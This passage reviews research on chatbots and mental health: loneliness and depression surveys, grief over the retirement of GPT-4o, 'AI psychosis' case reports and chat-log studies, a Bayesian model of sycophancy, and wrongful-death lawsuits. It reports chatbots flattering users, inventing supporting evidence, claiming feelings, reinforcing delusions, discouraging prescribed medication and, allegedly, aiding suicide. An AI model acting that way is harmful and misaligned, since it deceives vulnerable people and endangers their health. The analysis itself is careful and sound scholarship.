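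People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later. People who increased their social use of chatbots also tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. This suggests a loop in which lonely people turn to chatbots and become a little lonelier as a result.

Whether chatbot use predicted later loneliness depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. It did when they used a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes this to social connection being a more stable trait, which a few months of chatting would be unlikely to change. The isolation result could also be due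 to chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

The researchers tested whether major life events, such as a breakup or a move, could explain the link between loneliness and chatbot use by increasing both. These events did not predict more chatbot use. Other changes, such as gradually worsening depression, could still have affected both.

"Social use" was also a broad category. By Hedrih's description, it included asking for advice on life decisions as well as regular conversation and companionship. Someone who used a chatbot to weigh up a job offer would count alongside someone who talked to one every night for company. The study is therefore evidence about personal use in general, and can't show whether reasoning with a chatbot about personal matters carries the same risk.

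### Personal use and work use

Large surveys can distinguish between purposes of AI use, though most collect answers from each person only once. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 20,847 people who completed a standard depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 27, in spring 2025. After adjustment for age, income, education and similar differences, people who used AI every day scored about one point higher than those who never did. Of those who used it at least daily, 32.0% reached the threshold for moderate depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else.

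Personal use of AI was associated with scores 0.31 points higher on the questionnaire (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.52), while use for work or school had no significant link with symptoms. These results alone don't show that personal use causes depressive symptoms or that use for work or school is harmless.

The survey can't support that conclusion, because "personal" was a single answer option that covered recipes and holiday plans as well as romance. It would also include someone reasoning through a divorce. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2026) raised this problem, asking whether people were using AI for emotional advice, for information or to improve their writing. The personal and work groups also overlapped. Among daily users, 87% used AI for personal purposes and 48% for work, so at least 35% did both.

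Work use may also look safe because people who use AI at work generally have jobs, and people with jobs tend to be less depressed than people without them. The analysis adjusted for income but not employment. Perlis and colleagues say that their results for personal use fit equally well with depression leading people to use AI more. Still, a headline linking "AI use" to depression is too broad, since the survey found no such link for work or school use.

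*Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, makes it harder to defend a simple division between AI tools and companions. How often students used AI was not linked to depressive symptoms, but what they used it for sometimes was. Students who used it to search for information or translate had slightly fewer symptoms. Those who used it for companionship had slightly more (a coefficient of 0.039), but so did those who used it for help with writing (0.060) or programming (0.057). Struggling students may ask for more help with their essays, but they may also seek more companionship, so the survey can't show that either use causes symptoms. Suh and colleagues' one-year follow-up gives another reason not to assume that practical use is safe.

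### Displacement or selection?

There are two main explanations for why companion users tend to be worse off. Chatbots may displace contact with other people, or people who are already lonely may choose chatbots, an effect researchers call selection.

Users' accounts are consistent with a selection effect, in which people who are already distressed are more likely to start using AI companions. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research in which Replika users' Reddit posts contained more signs of loneliness and depression than those of comparison groups. But in interviews with 18 companion users, people often said they had turned to AI during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. Unless the comparison groups were going through equally hard times, their posts would have shown fewer signs of distress even if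 Replika had no effect.

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular companion users and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Personality, the size of users' social networks and whether their use was problematic were better predictors. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion users reported higher wellbeing, especially if they were lonely.

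Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions. This may be because these users were harmed the most, or because they had the most reason to seek support.

The best evidence for displacement comes from an experiment in which researchers assigned people to groups, so selection can't explain the difference between them. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a working paper on 12,365 French adults. For 28 days, half held personal conversations with chatbots and the rest went about their normal lives. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations, but by the end they reported more loneliness and less satisfaction with life than the others. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person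 with friends and family.

This result is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show which part of the task caused the harm. The comparison group had no daily task, and discussing one's personal life every day for a month might encourage brooding even without a chatbot. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suspects that some conversations prolonged rumination. A group that wrote in a journal would help separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of daily reflection. The University of British Columbia trial had such a group, and students who talked to a chatbot ended up no lonelier than those who kept a journal. Also, with more than 12,000 participants, even a very small average difference would be statistically significant.

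Both explanations are probably partly right. Selection likely accounts for much of the gap between users and non-users in one-off surveys, since loneliness predicted later chatbot use on both of Folk and Dunn's measures. The French experiment is good evidence that some displacement happens too. Judging by the Character.AI figures, displacement has little effect on the average user's wellbeing, but a few people could have given up most of their contact with others without changing the average much.

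Chatbot use can also lead people to talk to each other. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used AI to prepare for it, and the others used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Their preparation resembles Nora's request for help before ringing her sister, and the result suggests that whether chatbot use displaces human contact depends partly on what the person wants from the chat.

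### When a companion changes overnight

When companies alter or withdraw a chatbot without asking its users, the reactions offer evidence about attachment that a questionnaire can't easily provide. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports an analysis by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two such changes. When Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, the share of negative posts on its forum rose from 13% to 38%. When OpenAI replaced GPT‑4o with GPT‑5 in August 2025, the share on the ChatGPT forum rose from 20% to 33%.

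Many users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, roughly 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope". These figures are based on the wording of posts, and the researchers did not assess anyone clinically. Upset users also have more reason to post after an update, so the share of negative posts can rise faster than the share of unhappy users.

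The stronger reaction on the Replika forum fits how close its users feel to their companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes surveys in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users felt less close to ChatGPT than to any of the people they were asked about. People do become attached to general assistants, but this seems much less typical.

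Such grief doesn't show that the relationship did harm. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. He thinks the danger is that a company's decisions can then hurt its users. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) adds that users get no closure when an update or shutdown ends such a relationship.

### The retirement of GPT‑4o

GPT‑4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT‑5 on 7 August 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI restored GPT‑4o within days. But from September, ChatGPT could switch to a different model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. People who confided in GPT‑4o could therefore lose it for part of a chat even while it was officially available.

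On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT‑4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would retire GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some paying users needed time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT‑4o's warmth. It also said that newer models now offered more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT‑4o each day. Business customers could keep it in their customised chatbots until 3 April.

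Based on ChatGPT's user numbers from October 2025, that share could be as many as 800,000 people. Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, and that one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband.

Some protesters had complaints other than the loss of a companion. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. People wrote about the value of a long relationship, but they also questioned whether the replacement was good enough and whether OpenAI had made the decision fairly. Lai found the same complaint about fairness in the first wave of protest, when one user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Some of the anger was about having no say, and a company could reduce that anger by giving users notice and a choice, whether or not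 they were dependent.

Many protesters said that the newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this by giving three OpenAI models 14 emotionally difficult scenarios and scoring 2,100 responses. GPT‑4o's empathy scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of o4-mini and GPT‑5-mini. The latter two are small models, not the full versions of GPT‑5 that replaced GPT‑4o for most users, so the test doesn't prove the protesters wrong. The scripted scenarios also left out the months of conversation that people had shared with GPT‑4o, and people may have missed a familiar manner that no empathy score would capture.

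## How to judge a report that a chatbot caused delusions

People who mourned GPT‑4o were upset about a real event. Other users of the same model developed false beliefs, such as that they had awakened a conscious mind inside the software. Relatives and journalists often say that the chatbot caused such beliefs. To judge that claim, we need to know what else was happening in the person's life and how often people develop such beliefs without a chatbot.

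A delusion is a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence, so a badly mistaken belief is not necessarily a delusion. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) describes psychosis as a broader distortion of reality that shows itself mainly in delusions or hallucinations. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes mania as a period of extreme, sometimes reckless energy and elevated mood. Mania can also bring delusions, and several published cases of "AI psychosis" are cases of mania. This makes the cause harder to judge, because a manic person sleeps little and talks a lot, and a chatbot is available all night. Heavy chatbot use may therefore be a result of the mania rather than its cause.

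Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, warned in an August 2023 editorial that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. He suggested that the conversations seem very real while the technology is hard to understand, which leaves room for paranoia (summarised in *The Parallel Consultation*). He based the warning on little more than a "gut feeling" from trying ChatGPT himself, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. He has since stressed chatbots' tendency to agree with users. He is "quite certain" that chatbots can trigger delusions, but adds that his opinion is uninteresting until researchers test it.

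### How a spiral might develop

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a mechanism that often starts with ordinary use. For example, an invented maths teacher, Paul, asks a chatbot for help with a lesson on prime numbers, and comes to trust it because it helps him well. Paul also lives alone and has been anxious since his father died. Most anxious people never become psychotic, but anxiety and low mood often precede psychosis, and they can make a person look for a reason why everything feels strange.

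One night Paul mentions a pattern he noticed in the primes. The chatbot calls it original and offers to explore it further, and he stays up until four, after a friend would have gone to bed. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists disturbed sleep and social withdrawal among the ways chatbot use might raise the risk of psychosis.

Over the next week the chatbot keeps agreeing that the pattern matters and invents evidence for it. (Engineers call such inventions hallucinations, but they have nothing to do with hearing voices.) Paul starts to find the pattern in bus numbers and receipts. Psychiatrists call this aberrant salience, seeing deep personal meaning in neutral information. When a colleague tells him that the pattern is well known, he stops talking to her. The chatbot still agrees with him, and he has lost the person most likely to offer an ordinary explanation.

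Clinicians have described this kind of drift. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* says that a minority of users move towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. But the illness could also come first. If Paul was already becoming ill, the illness could have kept him awake, turned him against his colleague and led him to use the chatbot every night. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider this order of events equally plausible. Alarming details in a news story, such as marathon sessions, lost sleep and withdrawal from friends, therefore fit both explanations.

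### Could it happen to a perfect reasoner?

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which an agreeable chatbot can mislead even a careful user. The user in the model is an ideal Bayesian, who gives a claim a probability and revises it by exactly the right amount when new evidence arrives, given what she believes about the source.

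Suppose Paul starts out 50% confident in the false claim that his pattern is a great discovery. In each round he voices an opinion on the claim, and the chance that he endorses it equals his current confidence in it. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing the wrong way. In an impartial reply, it reports one of them at random. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever best supports the opinion Paul has just voiced, even if it has to make that up. Paul assumes that every reply is impartial.

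Evidence for the false claim is more likely if the claim is true (3/5) than if it is false (2/5), so each supporting reply changes his odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (3/5 ÷ 2/5) = old odds × 1.5

One supporting reply raises Paul's confidence in the claim from 50% to 60%, five raise it to 88%, and twelve raise it past 99%. Each reply against the claim cancels one in favour, so his confidence depends on how many more replies support the claim than oppose it.

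With an impartial chatbot, 40% of replies support the false claim and the truth nearly always wins. If 80% of replies are sycophantic, the chance that the next reply supports the false claim is

(0.8 × Paul's current belief) + (0.2 × 0.4).

The chance of confirmation is 48% when he is undecided, 56% once he is 60% confident, and 80% once he is 90% confident, so a single early confirmation is enough to make another more likely than not. The chatbot has no plan to persuade him of anything and would have amplified the truth just as readily if he had happened to voice that first.

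Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot but happened in half the conversations with a completely sycophantic one. Even 10% sycophancy detectably raised the rate.

They then tried two remedies, which both helped but didn't solve the problem. The first was a chatbot that never states a falsehood. It can still choose which truths to mention, and with two pieces of evidence there is a 64% chance that at least one favours the false claim. The second was to warn the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. Warned users did well against extreme sycophancy, which is easy to spot, but remained at some risk when up to half of the replies were sycophantic. In two real cases, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks suspected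 their chatbots of flattery but kept spiralling.

The model has important limits. Its user has no friends, books or doctors to consult, and would give up the false belief given enough contrary evidence, which a deluded person, by definition, wouldn't do. The user also starts out giving the false belief a 50% chance of being true. Someone who gave an idea a one-in-a-million chance would hardly ever voice it, so the chatbot would have almost nothing to agree with. Something else, such as mania, drugs or exhaustion, may first have to make a bizarre idea seem likely. The model is good evidence that sycophancy can make a sensible person confident of something false, but it can't show how often this happens or whether it leads to psychosis.

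### Three published cases

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history. He took magic mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event, and slept about five hours in total over six nights. He spent much of that week talking to GPT‑4o about what he took to be a spiritual awakening, and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. He also had gambling debts and stress at work. Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause and that any contribution from the chatbot is speculative.

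*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who went to hospital after a week of cold symptoms and total insomnia. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Over three months, she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, which had told her that a romantic interest returned her feelings and suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she probably had a virus, and she had been drinking strong energy drinks. She also had a history of anxiety and depressive symptoms, and mood disorders ran in her family. About two months later she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. She may well have become manic at some point anyway, though staying up for five hours a night with a chatbot could have made the episode happen sooner.

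*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man whose illness clearly came before his heavy chatbot use. He already believed that online media were sending him coded messages when doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic. Over the following weeks, he began to spend most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. The chatbot didn't start his illness, but it probably made it harder to treat.

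### What to ask about a case

Four questions help to separate these possibilities. No single answer is decisive.

| Question | Points towards the chatbot | Points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| What came first? | Weeks of heavy use before any odd belief | Odd beliefs, racing thoughts or sleepless nights before the heavy use |
| What else was present? | Little that could explain the episode | Drugs, infection, earlier illness or a family history |
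| What does the transcript show? | The chatbot introduced the belief or argued against the user's doubts | The user arrived with the belief, or asked for role-play |
| What happened when use stopped? | Symptoms eased with no other change | Symptoms continued, or eased after several changes at once |

Families often learn about the chatbot late. The girl's parents found her messages only after they had taken away her phone. By then, families may easily misremember the illness as starting with the chatbot, so dated messages are better evidence than memory. Sleep records or texts to friends can help show when the person began to change.

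A statement that someone had "no history of mental illness" is weaker evidence against other causes than it seems. By definition, no one has a history of psychosis before their first psychotic episode, and a person without one can still have other risk factors. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe, after long sessions with a chatbot, that she could communicate with her dead brother. She had also been short of sleep and was taking prescription stimulants.

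Transcripts are most useful when they are complete, because a few quoted lines can make a conversation look better or worse than it was. The man who took mushrooms gave his doctors one long conversation in full. In it, ChatGPT advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. It also told him "You're not lost in delusion" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. Nothing in the transcript suggests he asked for flattery, though he could have in another chat.

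Without a transcript, even basic facts can be uncertain. In an earlier case, a man developed psychosis after consuming bromide, reportedly on a chatbot's suggestion. HT World's *Journal warns against using ChatGPT for health* reports that his doctors could not see the conversation, so they could not tell what advice he had received. If the chatbot did recommend bromide, it harmed him through bad advice about chemicals rather than by agreeing with a delusion.

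Recovery after someone stops using a chatbot is hard to interpret because doctors rarely change only one thing. The man in his 30s had a care plan that included "no ChatGPT", but he was also in hospital, sleeping again and away from drugs. He later refused his antipsychotic and kept improving, which would fit the effects of the earlier drugs wearing off. The 19-year-old cut down on Noah around when he switched to a long-acting injection, and his stability closely followed the injections. Better evidence would be a patient who recovered, went back to the chatbot with nothing else changed, and became ill again.

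### What the chat logs show

Doctors usually first see a patient after the delusional spiral is over. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines how such spirals unfold, using 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. Many of these people came from a support group. The researchers wrote 28 descriptions of things a user or a chatbot might do, and had a language model check every message against them.

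Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots gave grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2%. One told a user that an idea was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was much more likely to express it too, and to claim sentience, in its next few messages.

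Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Talking about love may keep people chatting, but people who are already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to talk about love.

*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports the most quoted result, that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The paper gives both this figure and "more than 80%". This result is also the easiest to misread, because the category includes summarising what the user has just said, as good listeners do. The chatbots did this in 36.3% of their messages. The labels are also rough, since a language model assigned them and its labels matched those of most of the human raters on only 77.9% of the messages they checked.

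Moore and colleagues left out logs with no sign of delusions and had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so their study can't show how often chatbots lead to delusions or whether this much praise is unusual. It does show that in these 19 cases the chatbots themselves contributed a good deal of the strange material. Moore was suitably careful in telling Dupré that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" the spirals.

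### What hospital records show

Psychiatric records include people who never contacted a support group or a journalist. Petrova describes how Østergaard and two colleagues searched more than ten million clinical notes, on nearly 54,000 patients in one Danish region, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 patients, 11 of them through delusions. They also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

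Dividing 38 by 54,000 doesn't give the risk, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and probably missed many cases. They may also have been more likely to record worrying use than harmless use. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 cases the "tip of the iceberg", but he also thinks such notes have become more common partly because staff are paying more attention. The researchers stress that the notes can't establish cause.

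Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the US checked their records after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions. Among 215,712 people who had received mental health care there, such cases were rare, and were most common in people having their first episode of psychosis (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, Psychiatric News, 2026). First-episode patients made up 61% of the cases (*“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, Dolan, 2026), which does not mean that 61% of first-episode patients had delusions involving AI.

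Chatbots may help to trigger a first episode of psychosis in people who are close to one. But people in the early stages of psychosis often turn to search engines to make sense of what they are experiencing, and they may now ask a chatbot instead, perhaps more often than patients who already have a diagnosis and a doctor. Either explanation would make first episodes a large share of the cases.

### Tests with simulated users

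Researchers can test how a chatbot responds by writing the user's messages themselves. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a test in which Yeung and colleagues had simulated users express increasingly delusional ideas to several models. The models reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, and did so more when the user only hinted at them. A user who believes a phone mast is reading their thoughts might, for instance, ask only for the best material to line a bedroom wall, which isn't an obvious warning sign. In another test, published in *JAMA Psychiatry*, chatbots tended to validate delusional statements instead of offering help (PsyPost's *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*).

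The 26-fold ratio in that headline describes chatbot replies, not people's risk of psychosis. These tests are good evidence about how a particular model responds, and they let developers compare versions before release. But they involve no human user, so they can't show whether someone would become deluded or would close the app and ring a friend. Their results also go out of date quickly as companies replace their models. The man in Shah and Morrin's report later gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. But Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusional content in their participants' conversations with GPT‑5.

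### Episodes that would have happened anyway

With enough users, some will become psychotic soon after using a chatbot even if chatbots have no effect at all. Suppose that a billion people use them, and that 25 in every 100,000 would have a first psychotic episode in a given year without them. The rate is an assumption for the sake of the example, since real rates vary by age, place and definition. The expected number is

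1,000,000,000 × 25 ÷ 100,000 = 250,000 first episodes a year,

or nearly 700 a day. Halving or doubling the assumed rate gives 125,000 or 500,000.

Suppose also that one user in 50 talks to a chatbot intensively. If this had no effect on their risk, about 5,000 of them would still have a first episode each year. Every week, almost 100 families could truthfully say that a relative had talked to a chatbot for hours a day and then lost touch with reality. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases of all kinds when Chandra and colleagues wrote their paper. We can't conclude from that number alone that chatbots cause psychosis.

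Totals of published cases can also mislead because not every "case" is a patient. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists an expert commentary as Case 21 and a review of other research as Case 22.

But a serious harm could also go unnoticed. If intensive use doubled the risk, those 5,000 episodes would become 10,000, and the worldwide total would rise by 2%, from 250,000 to 255,000. Normal variation in hospital admissions could easily hide a rise that small, so a flat national rate of psychosis would not prove that chatbots are safe. OpenAI's weekly estimates can't settle the question either, because they include people who have been ill for years. A better study would record people's sleep, drug use and family history before they became heavy users, then compare their rate of first episodes with that of similar people who use chatbots lightly.

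### A cause, an amplifier or a new theme?

Some psychiatric writing treats AI mainly as new content for an old illness. People have built the technology of their time into their delusions for more than a century. A classic 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and later patients have blamed satellites and websites. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* places chatbots in this history, though it notes that their fluent replies encourage people to see an intention behind them. Unlike a satellite, a chatbot can answer a frightened person or tell a patient to stop taking medication, as Noah did, so new content can't fully explain every case.

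Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, suggest that chatbots act as "contextual modifiers" that combine with a person's existing vulnerability to shape the onset or form of psychosis. They make no claim about cause, but this middle position fits the evidence best. The evidence that chatbots amplify delusions is fairly strong, because transcripts show them elaborating on delusions and opposing treatment. It is harder to show that a chatbot triggered an episode that would otherwise have come later or not at all. The girl's sleepless nights make this plausible, but her virus and family history could also explain the episode.

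The strongest claim is that chatbots can cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Its supporters have in mind cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who within weeks believed that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. But nobody can know what would have happened to him without the chatbot, and a vulnerability to psychosis can stay hidden until the first episode. Tong and colleagues add that some reported cases may be strongly held ideas that a chatbot has reinforced, rather than psychosis. Chandra and colleagues' model fits such cases best, and sycophancy could well be the main cause of some of them.

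Reasoning with a chatbot does not protect people from any of this. Torres began with office tasks. Another man, whose case Olisaeloka and colleagues recount, began with his son's assignment and spent three weeks convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. Nine of the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied had developed pseudoscientific theories, on subjects such as faster-than-light travel. Most people use chatbots for practical things, so most future patients would start there too, and these histories don't show that practical questions are especially dangerous. But other people can check an intellectual idea, which they can't do with a private revelation. Paul could have asked another maths teacher about his pattern before he stayed up a second night.

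## Suicide and self-harm: the court cases and the safeguards that followed

Bereaved families are asking courts to decide whether a chatbot contributed to a relative's death, a question that experiments with contented volunteers cannot answer. Their lawsuits have made private conversations public and pushed companies to add safeguards. But a complaint gives only one side's account, and a settlement ends a case without establishing what happened. None of the cases below had reached a verdict by early December 2026.

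### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. She alleged that he had become intensely attached to a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character and increasingly isolated from other people. By her account, he mentioned suicidal thoughts in his last conversations with the chatbot, and it urged him to "come home". She accused the company of marketing an untested product without adequate safeguards.

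The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge let the case continue, writing that she was "not prepared" to accept the speech argument at that stage. A judge deciding such a request assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling left open whether the chatbot caused the death. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several others. The suits concerned injuries to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The companies did not disclose the terms.

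### Raine v. OpenAI

Setzer seems to have used Character.AI for companionship from the start. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By November he was confiding suicidal thoughts to it, and he died by suicide the following April. His case is the best-known example of someone who started using a chatbot for tasks and came to confide in it.

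His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him draft a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages but nobody acted. They argue that the company already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their legal claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

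OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that he also found information elsewhere. It also says that he got around the safeguards by pretending to write about a fictional character, and that he broke the terms of use. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called this response disturbing and objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports.

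Much of what the two sides say about the conversations could be true at once. Over seven months, a chatbot could recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give dangerous replies in between. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted the chats selectively and that the company has given the court the transcripts under seal. Outsiders therefore can't check how often each kind of reply occurred, or which came last.

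### The later suits

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, according to Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025). In February 2026, a California court grouped twelve cases under one judge, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) includes Raine among them. The judge can handle questions the cases share, such as what evidence OpenAI must hand over, but each family still has to prove what happened to its own relative.

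By July the group had grown to about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August Judge Ethan Schulman was still settling which lawyers would lead for the plaintiffs, who are also suing Microsoft (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). The litigation could last for years.

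A federal case running alongside these concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his paranoid delusions. In April 2026, Judge Seeborg refused to pause the suit brought by Soelberg's estate while the state courts dealt with his mother's death, the Daily Journal (2026) reports. The order allows the case to proceed in federal court but does not decide what caused either death.

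Most of the suits describe someone confiding in a chatbot. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) covers a mother who blames ChatGPT's design for her daughter's death. Two suits from October 2026 describe something closer to reasoning with a chatbot. In the first, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no known mental health problems, allege that ChatGPT led him unprompted into philosophical discussions that convinced him life was suffering. In a statement that the family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law, published with the complaint, his father describes "a few conversations" over three months. If his account is accurate, the harm required neither long hours of use nor a romantic attachment. But it is the plaintiffs' account, and teenagers often hide depression from the people around them.

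The second suit concerns bad advice. A 31-year-old woman in Seattle, who died of an epileptic seizure, had asked ChatGPT about lowering the dose of a medicine that she felt slowed her thinking. Her parents say ChatGPT encouraged her and wrote a plan lasting several weeks, and that she was taking none of the medicine by the end of it. She was using the chatbot to reason with personal context, and she needed it to tell her to ask her doctor first, since a helpline number would not have helped her.

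### What proving causation would take

Under California law, a family generally has to show that the company's conduct or product was a substantial factor in the death. It doesn't have to be the only cause, but it isn't a substantial factor if the person would have died anyway. A jury has to find it more likely than not that the conduct or product was a substantial factor, which is a lower standard than most scientists would accept.

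For their claim about flagged messages, the Raines would have to prove that OpenAI could have acted on the flags, that acting would have ended the conversations or brought in another person, and that Adam would then probably have lived. Company records can settle the first point and perhaps the second. The third concerns something that never happened, so a jury would have to infer it from evidence such as whether Adam was still looking for help and what he did right after particular replies.

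Lawyers will fight hardest over the user's earlier suicidal thoughts. OpenAI cites them as evidence of other causes, which they are. But they also make the danger easier to foresee, and a family can argue that a product used by hundreds of millions of people has to be safe for those who are already vulnerable. Whether the company should have foreseen the suicide matters a great deal because courts have often treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the causal link between a defendant's conduct and the death.

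As with reports of delusions, the best evidence would be a complete, dated transcript and records from before the person first confided in the chatbot. If the chatbot gave information that was freely available elsewhere, that weakens a claim that the harm would not have happened without its answers, but it does less to weaken a claim that the chatbot talked someone out of telling their mother.

### Deaths in the news

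*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases in which someone had a psychiatric crisis around the time they were using a chatbot. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 reported a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospitalisation. Where the person's age and the severity of the outcome were known, 19 of 21 articles about minors described a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults.

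The percentages count articles rather than cases, so a death that ten newspapers covered counts ten times. The review's abstract refers to 61 "cases", but there were only 36. The searches included phrases such as "ChatGPT suicide", which made suicide likely to be the most common outcome. All the articles appeared between September 2025 and January 2026, when the lawsuits were in the news. Of the 45 articles with information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit.

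The articles gave readers little help in judging the cause. Thirty-four relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one on police or medical records. Just four of the 71 mentioned an alternative explanation. Hudon accepts that such reports can't establish causation or show how common these deaths are. The review is more useful as a description of what the public has been told. Only 18 articles included crisis resources, such as the 988 line that people in the US can call or text, or Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK.

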